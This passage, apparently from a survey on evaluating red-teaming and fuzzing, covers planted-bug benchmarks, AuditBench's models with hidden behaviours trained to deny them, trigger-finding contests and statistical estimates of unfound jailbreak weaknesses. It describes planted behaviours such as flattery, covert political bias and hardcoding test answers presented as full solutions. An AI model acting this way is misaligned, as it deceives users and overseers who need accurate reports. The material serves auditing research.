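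The position of planted bugs also matters. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) used more than 80 years of processor time to run eight fuzzers on 20 programs with planted bugs. Of the 204 bugs planted in three of those programs, 172 were at most one step from code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour. LAVA can plant bugs only along a path that the program has already taken when processing a sample file, so the bugs tend to be near easily reached code.

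The programs also contained at least 50 publicly reported real bugs, and the fuzzers found none of them, partly because of the experiment's set-up. Most of the real bugs needed a memory checker that was switched off, and 17 of them, in the network tool tcpdump, needed command-line options that the experiment didn't use. In a later experiment elsewhere, improved fuzzers occasionally found three of four real bugs in another of the programs. The distance of real bugs from easily reached code is better evidence that they are harder to find. Two real bugs that needed no memory checker were each at least two functions away from such code.

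A planting method can also leave a shortcut to finding the bugs. AFL found 15 of 861 planted bugs without a dictionary, but 655 when Bundt and colleagues gave it a dictionary of the constants in each program, which included the numbers that trigger many of the bugs. They still consider planted bugs worth improving, because they are easy to produce in large numbers and good at exposing particular weaknesses in a fuzzer. More realistic methods now exist, such as *FIXREVERTER* (Zhang, Patterson and colleagues, 2022), which plants bugs by undoing code that resembles past bug fixes.

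Researchers have been slow to switch from LAVA-M to Magma. *SoK* found that 17% of the 150 fuzzing papers it reviewed used LAVA-M and only 4% used Magma, although some recent papers kept LAVA-M just to allow comparison with older results.

### AuditBench: 56 models with hidden behaviours

Alignment auditing is the search for unintended behaviour that a model may not disclose. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this, built by planting behaviours in language models. The attacker is not told which behaviour to elicit, so it has to question the target, work out what is wrong and describe it.

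There are 14 behaviours. For example, one model always flatters the user, and another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests when discussing policy. A third hardcodes the expected test results when given impossible programming problems and presents this as a full solution.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct in two ways. In one, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In the other, they trained it on 40,000 fictional documents that describe a model with the behaviour. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so the researchers added training against confession, with one of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the model on conversations with the confessions removed. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also used the original confessions as examples of what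 not to write. Each planting method was combined with each method of training against confession, and applying these four combinations to 14 behaviours produced 56 models.

The attacker is an agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A language model acts as judge and records a success if any of the ten matches. The researchers tested 13 tool set-ups and ran each 16 times on every model, which makes 896 runs per set-up. These are some of the results:

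| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only (the default) | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Text completion makes the target continue plain text, user sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling sets the opening words of its answer. In the scaffolded versions, a second model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time and the agent receives all the responses. Honesty steering changes the target's internal activations to push it towards honest answers.

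The tools without scaffolding barely changed the result, partly because the agent often ignored them. It never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Scaffolding also gives the agent more data. The 25,000-token limit excludes tool output, so a single call can add 100 responses from the target while using little of the agent's token budget. The comparison therefore shows which set-up works best under this limit, but not which uses calls to the target most efficiently.

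Petri is an open-source auditing tool that turns short instructions into long test conversations with a target. Sheshadri and colleagues ran its first version with its 106 default instructions, three times on each model, and gave the agent summaries of the 50 most suspicious conversations. The 30.9% is the success rate of an agent that reads Petri's output, not of Petri itself. With the summaries, the agent identified models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them, but its score on models that secretly protect animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. Many of the default instructions concern high-stakes sabotage, which has little to do with most of the planted behaviours. Agents that read the summaries also questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri,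 such as self-preservation.

### How the training recipe changes the ranking

Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% of runs on those with KTO. Each recipe supplies a quarter of the runs, so the overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on the models that learned from conversations. The same tool would have scored about 85% on a benchmark made only of document-trained models.

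KTO models trained on conversations were the hardest to audit. On these, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than the default agent, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. The effect of white-box tools, which read or alter the target's internal activations, also depended on how the target was trained. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on SFT models trained on documents, but lowered it by three to four points on both kinds of KTO model.

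Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which recipe best represents future models, and they warn that a benchmark with only one recipe could create false confidence. The 58.0% is an average over the mix of recipes they chose, so a safety team should look first at the results for each recipe.

### AuditBench as an experiment

AuditBench has 896 runs per set-up, but they are clustered in only 14 behaviours, and the effect of a change to the agent can vary widely between behaviours. Compared with the default agent, the agent with Petri's summaries did 37.5 points better on deference to users and 36 points worse on animal welfare. Even if the difference were identical for the other 12 behaviours, the 95% margin of error for the average across behaviours would be about 8 points. The measured difference is 4.6 points, so we can't tell from these results whether the summaries would help or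 hurt on behaviours in general.

Scaffolded text completion's lead of 22.5 points is much less likely to be due to chance. If its advantage had a standard deviation of 25 points across behaviours, the margin of error would be about 14 points. But this calculation treats the behaviours as a random sample, and the researchers picked them.

Allowing ten guesses rewards agents for guessing broadly. If there were 40 plausible behaviours, an agent that named ten at random without looking at the target would be right 25% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single guess. None of the 13 set-ups measures how well an agent does without access to the target, and this baseline would take little work to add. The agent could also rank its guesses, so that the tester could report how often the first one is right.

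The benchmark doesn't penalise wrong guesses, though they take the agent time. If each successful list contains one correct guess, a success rate of 58% means that only about 6% of all guesses are correct, which would matter to a developer who had to investigate every guess. Since all 56 models have a planted behaviour, the benchmark also can't measure how often an agent would report one in a normal model. Adding models without a planted behaviour, and letting the agent answer "nothing found", would fix this. Some guesses scored as wrong may be true, because Llama has quirks of its own, and Sheshadri and colleagues concede that these complicate the scoring.

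The researchers also tuned partly on the test set, using 12 of the 56 models to develop the tools. They used quick substitute tests instead of full agent runs, which probably limits the bias, but a separate result for the other 44 models would be cleaner.

The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than faults that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model, while a natural fault may be more spread out. Their best tool, text completion, may also benefit from an artefact, because it makes the target continue plain text and works best on models that learned their behaviour from plain text. A list of constants similarly helped AFL find LAVA's bugs. But the planted behaviours may be harder to find in one respect, because ordinary training doesn't specifically teach a model to deny a particular fault.

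The researchers also note that their main results come from a single base model, although they have released versions based on Qwen 3 14B too. They think more work on the tools could improve the agent's performance, so a low score for a tool doesn't prove that the underlying idea is bad.

### Auditing games and trigger-finding competitions

Before AuditBench, researchers tested auditing methods in games where organisers planted a behaviour in a model, kept it secret and gave human teams tools for finding it. In a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four teams discovered that the model had a hidden objective of exploiting errors in its reward system. Skilled people can therefore find such an objective, but the result is weak evidence of how often they would. With four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%, and all four investigated the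 same planted objective.

Human games are also hard to repeat, because teams that have learned the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues give this as a reason for using agents, which can start fresh each time. People may still notice things that an agent misses, so a human game is a useful check on whether an agent benchmark ranks tools sensibly.

Competitions let more groups try to find planted weaknesses. Rode0day, the source of most of the programs that Bundt and colleagues tested, was a recurring contest to find planted software bugs. In a contest for language models, the organiser can train a model to produce an unwanted output whenever the prompt contains a secret phrase, called a trigger, which contestants then try to find. The Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, included a contest of this kind.

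A contestant may find a phrase that produces the unwanted output but differs from the one the organiser planted. If the score counts only exact matches, this discovery counts as a failure. If any phrase that works is accepted, a contestant can get full marks without finding any of the planted phrases. The tester should report both scores, because an attacker that is good at forcing outputs may be poor at finding planted phrases.

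A trigger gives clear ground truth because the organiser knows the exact phrase, but it is an unusual weakness. Most jailbreaks work in many wordings, and an attacker can often tell from a partial answer that it is getting closer. An attacker searching for a trigger may get no such hint until it has found nearly the whole phrase. Skill at finding triggers is therefore relevant to the threat of poisoned models, but may not predict skill at finding ordinary jailbreaks.

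### Pooling the attackers' own finds

Testers can't always plant weaknesses, for example when the target is a commercial model they can't retrain. They can instead combine the verified finds from all the attackers and use that list as ground truth. The list then contains real weaknesses in the model they care about. But it omits any weakness that every attacker missed, so recall measured against it is too high.

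The LAVA experiment shows how much pooling tools' findings can overstate recall. The fuzzer found 16 bugs and the symbolic execution tool found 27, with two in common, so the pool would have 41. Their recall would be 39% and 66% against this pool, but it was 0.7% and 1.2% against the full list of planted bugs. The small overlap suggested that many bugs remained undiscovered, and capture-recapture methods use such overlaps to estimate how many.

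Pooling also favours the attackers that contributed to the list. Suppose a new tool finds 30 bugs on the same programs, and only five of them are in the pool of 41:

| Tool | Bugs found | Recall against the old pool (41 bugs) | Recall after adding the new tool's finds (66 bugs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer | 16 | 39% | 24% |
| Symbolic execution | 27 | 66% | 41% |
| New tool | 30 | 12% | 45% |

The new tool found the most bugs, but it ranks last when the tester scores it against the old pool, which doesn't include its 25 new discoveries. Adding them to the pool moves it to first place.

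The tester therefore has to verify each newcomer's finds, add them to the pool and recalculate everyone's score. Recall figures from different dates are comparable only if they use the same version of the pool. Another option is to score each attacker only against weaknesses that the others found. This removes the advantage of having contributed to the pool, but gives no credit for unique finds, which can be a large share of the total. In the tests of *FIXREVERTER*, about 42 of the 219 bugs (19%) were each found by only one fuzzer.

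Adding the weaknesses that new agents find doesn't remove every bias from the pool. If most contributors are variants of PAIR, the pool will consist mainly of weaknesses that PAIR can find, and another variant will score well on it. An agent with ten times the budget of the others will also contribute more of the pool. A fairer pool would draw on several families of attack with similar budgets, plus some human red-teamers.

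Magma has a mild form of the same bias. When a bug report came without an input that triggered the bug, Hazimeh and colleagues used fuzzers to look for one, so the proven bugs tend to be ones that existing fuzzers can find. They accept this because any new fuzzer that triggers an unproven bug adds a proof to the benchmark. This approach works as long as somebody keeps the list of proven bugs up to date and reruns the older fuzzers when it changes.

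## Estimating how many weaknesses remain unfound

When a target has no planted weaknesses, nobody can count what an attacker missed, but the attacker's results give some evidence of how many weaknesses remain. An attacker that keeps finding new weaknesses has probably left others unfound, and one that keeps finding the same few may be running out of new ones to find. Ecologists face a similar problem when they use a sample of insects from a forest to estimate how many species they haven't caught. Software testers have borrowed most of their formulas for this problem from ecologists.

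### When every attempt fails

Even a test with no successes limits how often the attack can work. Let p be the attacker's chance of success on one attempt. If attempts are independent, n of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is about 1% after 300 failures in a row and about one in 10,000 after 30,000.

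If p is at the 1% bound, an attacker who makes another 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The bound also applies only to this attacker, this mix of behaviours and this version of the target. It limits how often attempts succeed but not the number of weaknesses, so a hundred different weaknesses could together account for that 1%.

Attempts at the same behaviour are rarely independent, which raises the bound. Three attempts at each of 100 behaviours count as about 150 independent attempts if the intra-class correlation is 0.5, so the bound rises from 1% to 2%, or to 3% if the correlation is 1. The tester can't measure the correlation when nothing has succeeded, so it is safer to use the number of behaviours as n. The bound also rises if the judge misses successes. If it catches only 80% of them, a bound of 1% on recorded successes becomes 1.25% on real ones.

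### What rare finds reveal about missing ones

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats a fuzzing campaign as an ecological survey. Each input is like a captured insect, and its species is whatever the tester wants to count, such as the path the input takes through the program. In red teaming, each attempt would be a capture and each weakness a species, and all failed attempts would belong to one very common species.

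Böhme's main hypothesis is that the rare species in a sample, which here are weaknesses found only a few times, contain almost all the information about the missing ones. A weakness that turns up 50 times was unlikely to be missed. But if many weaknesses turn up only once, there are probably others just as rare that the attacker missed.

The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking Enigma codes, uses this idea to estimate the discovery probability, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new weakness:

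U = f₁/n.

The fraction f₁/n estimates the chance that one more attempt would find a new weakness, where f₁ is the number of weaknesses seen exactly once and n is the number of attempts, including failures. Each attempt in the log can be treated as if it came after all the others. It would then have added something new only if it found a weakness that no other attempt found, and f₁ of the n attempts did.

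The Chao1 formula estimates how many weaknesses are still unseen. With f₂ as the number seen exactly twice, it is

f₀ ≥ f₁²/(2·f₂).

The full version multiplies this by (n − 1)/n, which makes almost no difference in a long test.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 attempts succeed and reveal 40 distinct weaknesses, of which 18 appear once and 9 appear twice. The discovery probability is 18/1,000, or 1.8%, so finding the next new weakness should take about 56 attempts. Chao1 estimates that at least 18²/(2 × 9) = 18 weaknesses remain unseen, so the attacker has found at most about 40 of 58 weaknesses, or 69%.

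Both estimates are uncertain. Standard approximations give a 95% margin of about 1.2 percentage points for the discovery probability and a range of 6 to 55 for the Chao1 estimate. A version of Chao1 that also works when f₂ is zero, f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)), gives 15 instead of 18.

Chao1 is a lower bound because it is exact only when the rare weaknesses are about equally hard to find. If the example had 100 more weaknesses, each with a one-in-a-million chance of turning up on any attempt, the attacker would have only a 10% chance of finding even one of them in 1,000 attempts. The log would probably look the same, and Chao1 would still estimate 18 unseen weaknesses when the true number was 118.

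### Deciding whether to continue

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) asks how much the remaining risk would fall if a tester who had found nothing generated m more inputs. A similar question arises when the attacker has found something. Böhme gives a formula for the expected number of new species in m more attempts:

f₀ · [1 − (1 − f₁/(n·f₀ + f₁))^m].

In the example, another 1,000 attempts should reveal about 11 new weaknesses and lower the discovery probability to about 0.7%. Ecologists usually advise against extrapolating beyond twice the original sample size, which here means no more than 1,000 additional attempts.

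These estimates are a more reliable guide to when to stop than the time since the last discovery. Böhme ran AFL on the image library libjpeg-turbo for a week. After 12 hours, AFL had gone 18 minutes without finding a new path, but the Good-Turing estimate implied a new one about every minute and a half. After 24 hours, it had found a new path only 31 seconds earlier, although new paths were now about 15 minutes apart. A tester who stops running an attacker after an hour without a new finding could be misled in the same way.

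Chao1 estimates from the same campaign changed considerably over time. After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, including 447 seen once and 70 seen twice, which gives an estimated total of about 6,370. After 24 hours, the estimate was about 5,200. That was too low, because AFL had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week. The estimate was then 5,408, so the 12-hour estimate was probably too high.

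The fuzzer AFL ran on libjpeg-turbo for a week without causing a crash, so an estimate based on crashes alone would have been zero. Böhme instead counts every kind of outcome, including harmless ones. A first crash would be a new kind of outcome, so the chance of a crash is at most the chance of seeing anything new. This bounds the residual risk, the probability that the next input triggers a bug when none has been found so far.

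The tester could count the different sequences of tools that an agent uses. If 1,000 attempts all fail but 25 sequences appear only once, the next attempt has an estimated 2.5% chance of producing a new sequence. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the chance that an attempt succeeds, which is valid if the attempts are independent and the attacker doesn't change. The 2.5% estimate is still useful because it shows that the agent keeps doing new things, some of which may help an adaptive attacker improve.

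### Using the overlap between two attackers

Capture-recapture is named after a way of counting animals. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. With two attackers, the marked fish are the weaknesses that the first attacker found.

If attacker A finds 30 weaknesses and attacker B finds 24, with 12 in common, together they have found 42. B found 12 of A's 30, or 40%. If B is equally likely to find a weakness whether or not A found it, B has found about 40% of all the weaknesses. The estimated total is therefore

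30 × 24 / 12 = 60,

which leaves 18 that neither attacker found. The margin is wide even if the method's assumptions hold. A standard small-sample correction gives a total of about 59, with a 95% interval of roughly 42 to 75. The two attackers may have found everything, or they may have missed 33 weaknesses.

The estimate is too low when attackers have similar habits. Suppose a target has 100 weaknesses, 40 of which can be exploited through role play. Two role-play attackers each find a random 20 of those 40 and none of the other 60. About 10 of their finds overlap, so the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 10, or 40. That is the right number of role-play weaknesses, but it leaves out the other 60.

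Attackers with opposite habits cause the reverse error, making the estimate too high. If A and B shared only two finds instead of 12, the estimate would rise from 60 to 360, even if the overlap was small only because one attacker specialised in role play and the other in encodings. A third attacker can help expose such dependence. If A and B give a total of 60 but A and C give 150, the tester shouldn't trust either figure without checking what each attacker tends to find.

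Even attackers with completely different designs tend to find the same easy weaknesses, which also lowers the estimate, sometimes by a lot. The two tools tested on LAVA-M found 16 and 27 bugs, with two in common, so capture-recapture gives an estimate of 16 × 27 / 2, or 216 bugs, less than a tenth of the 2,265 planted. With only one bug in common, the estimate would have been 432, still less than a fifth of the true number.

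Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, point out that a lack of reliable benchmarks with known answers has limited tests of species-based estimates of maximum coverage. Red-teamers could test an estimator themselves by planting 50 weaknesses in a target, letting two attackers search it, and comparing the total estimated from their findings with 50.

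### Attackers that learn during the test

Good-Turing and Chao1 assume that each attempt is an independent draw and that the chance of finding each weakness stays the same throughout the test. Many attackers violate both assumptions. For example, when LLM-Fuzzer adds a successful template to its pool, it becomes more likely to find related weaknesses. Fuzzing researchers call the resulting error adaptive bias.

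Böhme recognised the problem in 2018 but expected it to shrink as discoveries became rarer. In 60 AFL campaigns of 100 hours each, on six programs, the estimates became more accurate as the campaigns went on, but early forecasts could still be far off. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo campaign, AFL had covered 70.5% of the program's statements. The formula predicted 71.7% at 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%.

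Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzers systematically and substantially underestimate the residual risk when the fuzzer learns from feedback. An engineer who relied on them might stop while the true risk was still far above the acceptable level, and reducing it to that level could take a campaign orders of magnitude longer.

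A red-teaming example shows how the error arises. An attacker spends 900 attempts on variations of a few role-play stories and finds each weakness several times. It then discovers that the target mishandles one file format, and in its last 100 attempts it finds six new weaknesses, once each. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next attempt finds a new weakness is 6/1,000, or 0.6%, from the whole log, but 6% from the last 100 attempts. The second estimate is better, although it is noisy because it depends on only six finds.

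The rule of three has the same problem. Suppose an attacker must first find a format that the target accepts, with a 0.2% chance per attempt, and that 20% of its later attempts succeed. It has a 55% chance of not finding the format in 300 attempts, so 300 straight failures would be unsurprising. The rule's 1% bound (3/300) would hold for the next attempt. But the attacker would have an 86% chance of finding the format within another 1,000 attempts, and its success rate would then rise to 20%.

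Böhme and colleagues propose two new classes of estimator, reset estimators and mean local estimators, to correct for adaptive bias. Liyanage (2021), in *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing*, reports that the mean local version of Good-Turing performed best. It almost never underestimated the true discovery probability and had the lowest variance.

A later method, from *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* by Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, also uses parts of a campaign, because a fuzzer changes less over a short stretch than over the whole run. It takes many overlapping stretches and shuffles the inputs within each, so that each resembles a campaign by a fuzzer that doesn't learn. It then estimates the rate of new coverage for each shuffled stretch and fits a line through the estimates to predict future rates. On four of five programs, its error was at least ten times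 smaller than the existing method's. The length of the stretches is a compromise, since short ones contain little data and long ones bring the bias back.

### Counting complete runs instead of attempts

A tester who has made many runs can avoid much of the problem by treating each complete run as one observation, because runs that start afresh with different random seeds are independent even though the attempts within each run are not. The same formulas then apply, where f₁ is the number of weaknesses found in exactly one run and f₂ is the number found in exactly two.

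If ten weaknesses each appear in exactly one of 20 runs and five each appear in exactly two, the next run should reveal 10/20, or 0.5, new weaknesses on average. The full Chao1 formula, with 20 in place of n, gives a lower bound of 9.5 unseen weaknesses. These estimates apply to more runs of the same length. A run ten times as long might reach weaknesses that none of the short runs could.

The 0.5 is an average number of discoveries, not the probability of finding anything new. If the ten weaknesses that appeared in only one run all came from four of the 20 runs, the chance that the next run finds something new is closer to 4/20, or 20%. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) makes the same correction for fuzzing, where one input can cover many pieces of code. In its example of an imaginary program, the 100th input enters a long section of new code, which raises the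 number of pieces seen only once from 4 to 1,021. Good-Turing then gives an impossible "probability" of 10.21. Only three of the 100 inputs reached code that no other input reached, so the corrected estimate is 3%.

On eight real programs, the corrected estimator's median error was one-fifth that of Good-Turing. A tester who waited for the Good-Turing estimate to fall below a chosen threshold would have wasted seven times as much testing time. Good-Turing can therefore be too high when discoveries come in clusters and too low when the attacker is learning. A red-teaming agent may both find weaknesses in clusters and learn as it attacks, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

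### Errors in the log

All of these estimates depend heavily on the rarest finds, which are also the most affected by mistakes. In the example with 1,000 attempts, about 800 failed, so a judge with a 1% false-positive rate would record about eight false successes. If each looked like a different weakness, only ten of the 18 weaknesses seen once would be real. Removing the false ones would lower the discovery probability from 1.8% to 1.0% and the Chao1 figure from 18 to about 6.

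The weaknesses seen once or twice account for only 36 responses, which a person could check in about 70 minutes at two minutes each. Missed successes are harder to correct. If the judge misses every success of one type, weaknesses of that type won't appear in the log. For this reason, Böhme limits his guarantees to errors that the checking tool can detect.

Stopping work on each behaviour at the first success also makes both estimates too high, because a weakness that would have appeared five times on one behaviour appears only once and looks rare. A tester who wants to estimate what remains should keep testing each behaviour after a success, at least for a random sample of behaviours.

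Random responses from the target are less of a problem. Böhme's framework requires the same input to belong to the same species every time, but it allows the tester to treat chance events as part of the input. If a prompt works only one time in five, its weakness appears in the log less often.

However, the target has to stay the same. Suppose a developer fixes ten of A's 30 finds before B starts, and 50 weaknesses remain. If B finds 40% of them, or 20, eight of these will be weaknesses A also found. Capture-recapture then gives an estimate of 30 × 20 / 8, or 75, although only 50 remain. Both attackers should therefore test the same frozen version. If a provider won't guarantee one, the tester can alternate short runs of A and B so that any update affects both.

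### How grouping changes the estimates

Even with a perfect judge, the tester must decide which successes count as the same weakness. Biologists have the same problem deciding which animals belong to the same species. Böhme cites a study in which experts asked whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee were right only 60% of the time.

The choice of grouping rule can change the estimates by a factor of a thousand. Here are three ways to group the same 200 successes from 1,000 attempts:

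| What counts as one weakness | Distinct weaknesses | Seen once | Seen twice | Discovery probability | Chao1 estimate of unseen weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each wording | 200 | 200 | 0 | 20% | at least 19,900 |
| Each underlying trick | 40 | 18 | 9 | 1.8% | at least 18 |
| Each broad attack style | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

If each wording counts as a separate weakness, every success looks new, even when the attacker is only rewording one story. The estimated share of new weaknesses among successes then stays at 100% however long the test runs. Counting only broad attack styles causes the opposite error, because the search seems complete as soon as each style has worked a few times.

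Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) face this problem in a study unrelated to attacks, *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*. They measure how well one language model can convey a concept to another in words. As part of this, they search for short pieces of text that improve a prompt and use a Chao estimate to work out how many they have yet to find. They count a piece only if it helps repeatedly, break it down into the smallest strings that still have an effect, and match strings from different searches by word overlap. Without rules like these, almost every rewording would count as a new find and keep the estimated novelty near 100%.

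Red-teamers could adapt this procedure by replaying each successful prompt, removing the parts that make no difference, and then grouping what is left. They should calculate the estimates under each grouping rule that fits their human labels. If one plausible rule gives 18 unseen weaknesses and another gives 200, they should report both.

In capture-recapture, a rule that distinguishes weaknesses too finely counts some shared finds as different, which raises the estimated total. For example, if it splits six of the 12 weaknesses that both A and B found into separate finds for each attacker, the estimate doubles from 60 to 120.

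### Why a low discovery probability doesn't mean a safe target

An attacker that sends the same prompt 1,000 times may find the same weakness repeatedly. No weakness then appears exactly once, so the attacker's estimated probability of discovering a new one is zero. That estimate is roughly correct for this attacker, but it reflects the attacker's lack of other prompts and doesn't measure how many weaknesses remain in the target.

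Böhme therefore limits all the estimates to inputs that the fuzzer can generate. Even a thorough survey of the world's rain forests would miss many species found only in Madagascar if it skipped the island. In red teaming, the skipped area might be a language the attacker never uses or a tool it never tries to exploit. A target could have dozens of weaknesses there without affecting the attacker's discovery probability.

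The discovery probability is also weighted by how often this attacker would hit each weakness, which may differ greatly from how often other people would. A weakness that the attacker hits once in a million attempts adds almost nothing to the discovery probability, but if ordinary users trigger it with a common request, it could cause harm every day. The estimate also doesn't account for severity.

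A lower discovery probability doesn't make one attacker better than another. If attacker A has found 10 weaknesses with a discovery probability of 0.1%, and attacker B has found 40 with a discovery probability of 1.8%, A is closer to the end of its search. But B has found more weaknesses and is more likely to find another, so a team with budget left should spend it on B.

The estimated total number of weaknesses an attacker could find is a better measure of its potential. Böhme proposes a similar measure of a fuzzer's effectiveness, and *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) uses the number of code elements a fuzzer can reach. But Chao1 gives only a lower bound on the total. If the bounds are 58 for B and 30 for A, A's true total could still be higher than B's.

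When an attacker's discovery probability becomes very low, the best next step is to try a different kind of attacker on the same version of the target. Suppose the first attacker's estimate is 0.1%, and the second finds five weaknesses that the first missed in its first 100 attempts. The 0.1% estimate may still have been accurate, because it covers only what the first attacker would find next.

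## Predicting success with more attempts or a stronger attacker

A safety team may only be able to run 100 attempts per behaviour but still need to know what an outsider could achieve with 10,000. Statistical models can help forecast this if the attacker stays the same, but they are of very little help in predicting what a different attacker would do.

### Why the average success rate is not enough

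Two attackers with the same one-attempt ASR can have very different ASRs after ten attempts. For example, an attacker with a 20% chance of success on every behaviour will have a higher ASR with more attempts, while one that always succeeds on a fifth of the behaviours and always fails on the rest will not. A forecast therefore has to account for how success probabilities vary across behaviours.

Success rates near zero are the hardest to measure. A behaviour that breaks on average once in 10,000 attempts has a 99% chance of not breaking in 100 attempts, and in the log it then looks the same as a behaviour that never breaks. Over 10,000 attempts, it has a 63% chance of breaking. Any forecast beyond the tested budget therefore depends on an assumption about how many such behaviours there are.

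### The Beta model

Feng and colleagues assume that the success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The height of the curve at probability p is proportional to

p^(a − 1) · (1 − p)^(b − 1),

and the average probability is a/(a + b). If a and b are both large, nearly all behaviours are close to the average. If both are far below 1, most behaviours break almost always or almost never. With a = 1 and a larger b, the curve is highest at zero and falls steadily from there.

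A behaviour with success probability p survives K independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^K. Multiplying the curve by this factor has the same effect as replacing b with b + K. The expected share of behaviours still unbroken after K attempts is therefore

B(a, b + K) / B(a, b),

where B(a, b), the Beta function, is the total area under the unscaled curve. ASR@K is 1 minus this share.

Under this model, successes also become rarer as attempts accumulate. Among behaviours that have survived j attempts, the average chance of success on the next attempt is a/(a + b + j). With a = 1 and b = 19, this chance starts at 5% and falls to 0.8% after 100 failures. It falls because the easier behaviours tend to be broken first, not because any behaviour becomes harder to break.

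For large K, the unbroken share shrinks in proportion to K^(−a), so each tenfold increase in attempts divides it by 10^a. If a is 0.3, the share halves, and if a is 1, it falls to a tenth. The value of a depends on the shape of the curve near zero, and a larger a means that the remaining behaviours break sooner. (Feng and colleagues state the reverse in one passage, but their own formulas imply this.)

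### How well SABER predicts

Their method, SABER, makes n attempts at every behaviour, counts the successes and finds the a and b that make those counts most likely. The version that worked best then starts from the measured ASR@n and uses only a to extend the curve to a larger budget N:

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^a.

If an attacker has broken 70% of behaviours after 100 attempts and a is 0.3, the unbroken share should halve from 30% to 15% by 1,000 attempts, giving a forecast success rate of 85%.

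Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 HarmBench requests with three attackers, two targets and two judges. One attacker makes random changes to the text, one (ADV-LLM) is a model trained to write suffixes, and one (Jailbreak-R1) is a reasoning model that rewrites the request. They used 100 attempts per request to predict ASR@1000, then ran the longer test. These are some of the results with one of the judges:

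| Attacker and target | Measured ASR@1000 (%) | SABER (%) | Naive forecast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini | 75.2 | 74.3 | 63.4 |
| Random text changes on GPT-4.1-mini | 92.6 | 89.4 | 77.2 |
| Random text changes on Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6 | 96.4 | 81.1 |
| Jailbreak-R1 on Llama-3.1-8B | 98.7 | 96.4 | 86.5 |

Across all 12 combinations, SABER was off by 1.66 percentage points on average and the naive forecast by 12.04. SABER's largest error was about six points.

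The naive forecast is a weak baseline, though, because it treats each behaviour's observed success rate as its true probability. A behaviour with no successes in 100 attempts counts as unbreakable, and one with a single success counts as almost certain to break within 1,000. In practice, it predicts that ASR will stop rising at 100 attempts, so SABER's low error of 1.66 points is better evidence for the method than its improvement over the naive forecast.

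SABER also works with less data. With 50 attempts per request instead of 100, the average error in predicting ASR@1000 was 2.3 points. When Feng and colleagues fitted the model to 40 of the 159 requests, the error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points. They also inverted the formula to predict how many attempts an attacker would need to reach a 95% success rate. In three examples, the forecasts were 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the measured numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

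Forecasts like these can change which attacker a team considers stronger. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM had a higher one-attempt ASR than random text changes, but it fell behind by the 15th attempt and was 17 points lower at 1,000.

These predictions apply only to attackers whose attempts are independent, not to those that learn from refusals. Feng and colleagues also caution that the fitted a and b are specific to one list of behaviours and one combination of attacker, target and judge. The judge's accuracy matters more here than in an ordinary test, because false positives add up over attempts and the forecast includes them.

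The Beta curve may be wrong too. It assumes that every behaviour can be broken, so it always predicts an ASR of 100% in the end. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a share of unbreakable behaviours to the model and fitted it to 100 attempts at each of 100 behaviours on three defended open models. At 100 attempts, the fitted curves predicted ASRs of 55.3%, 18.9% and 9.3%, but the measured rates were 67%, 22% and 15%. Because the curves didn't match the data they were fitted to, they can't be trusted at 1,000 attempts, and the researchers drew no conclusion about larger budgets. They attribute the poor fit to the mix of behaviours in their data, where some broke on nearly every attempt and many others only rarely.

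They fitted the curve by a simpler method than SABER's, so this is not a direct test of SABER, but it does suggest that every forecaster should check the model against attempts already made. The anchored formula passes through the measured ASR@n by construction, which can hide a poor fit. A tester with 100 attempts per behaviour can fit the model to the first 20, predict ASR@100 and compare the prediction with the result. If the prediction fails over this fivefold extension, there is little reason to believe a tenfold extension beyond the measured data.

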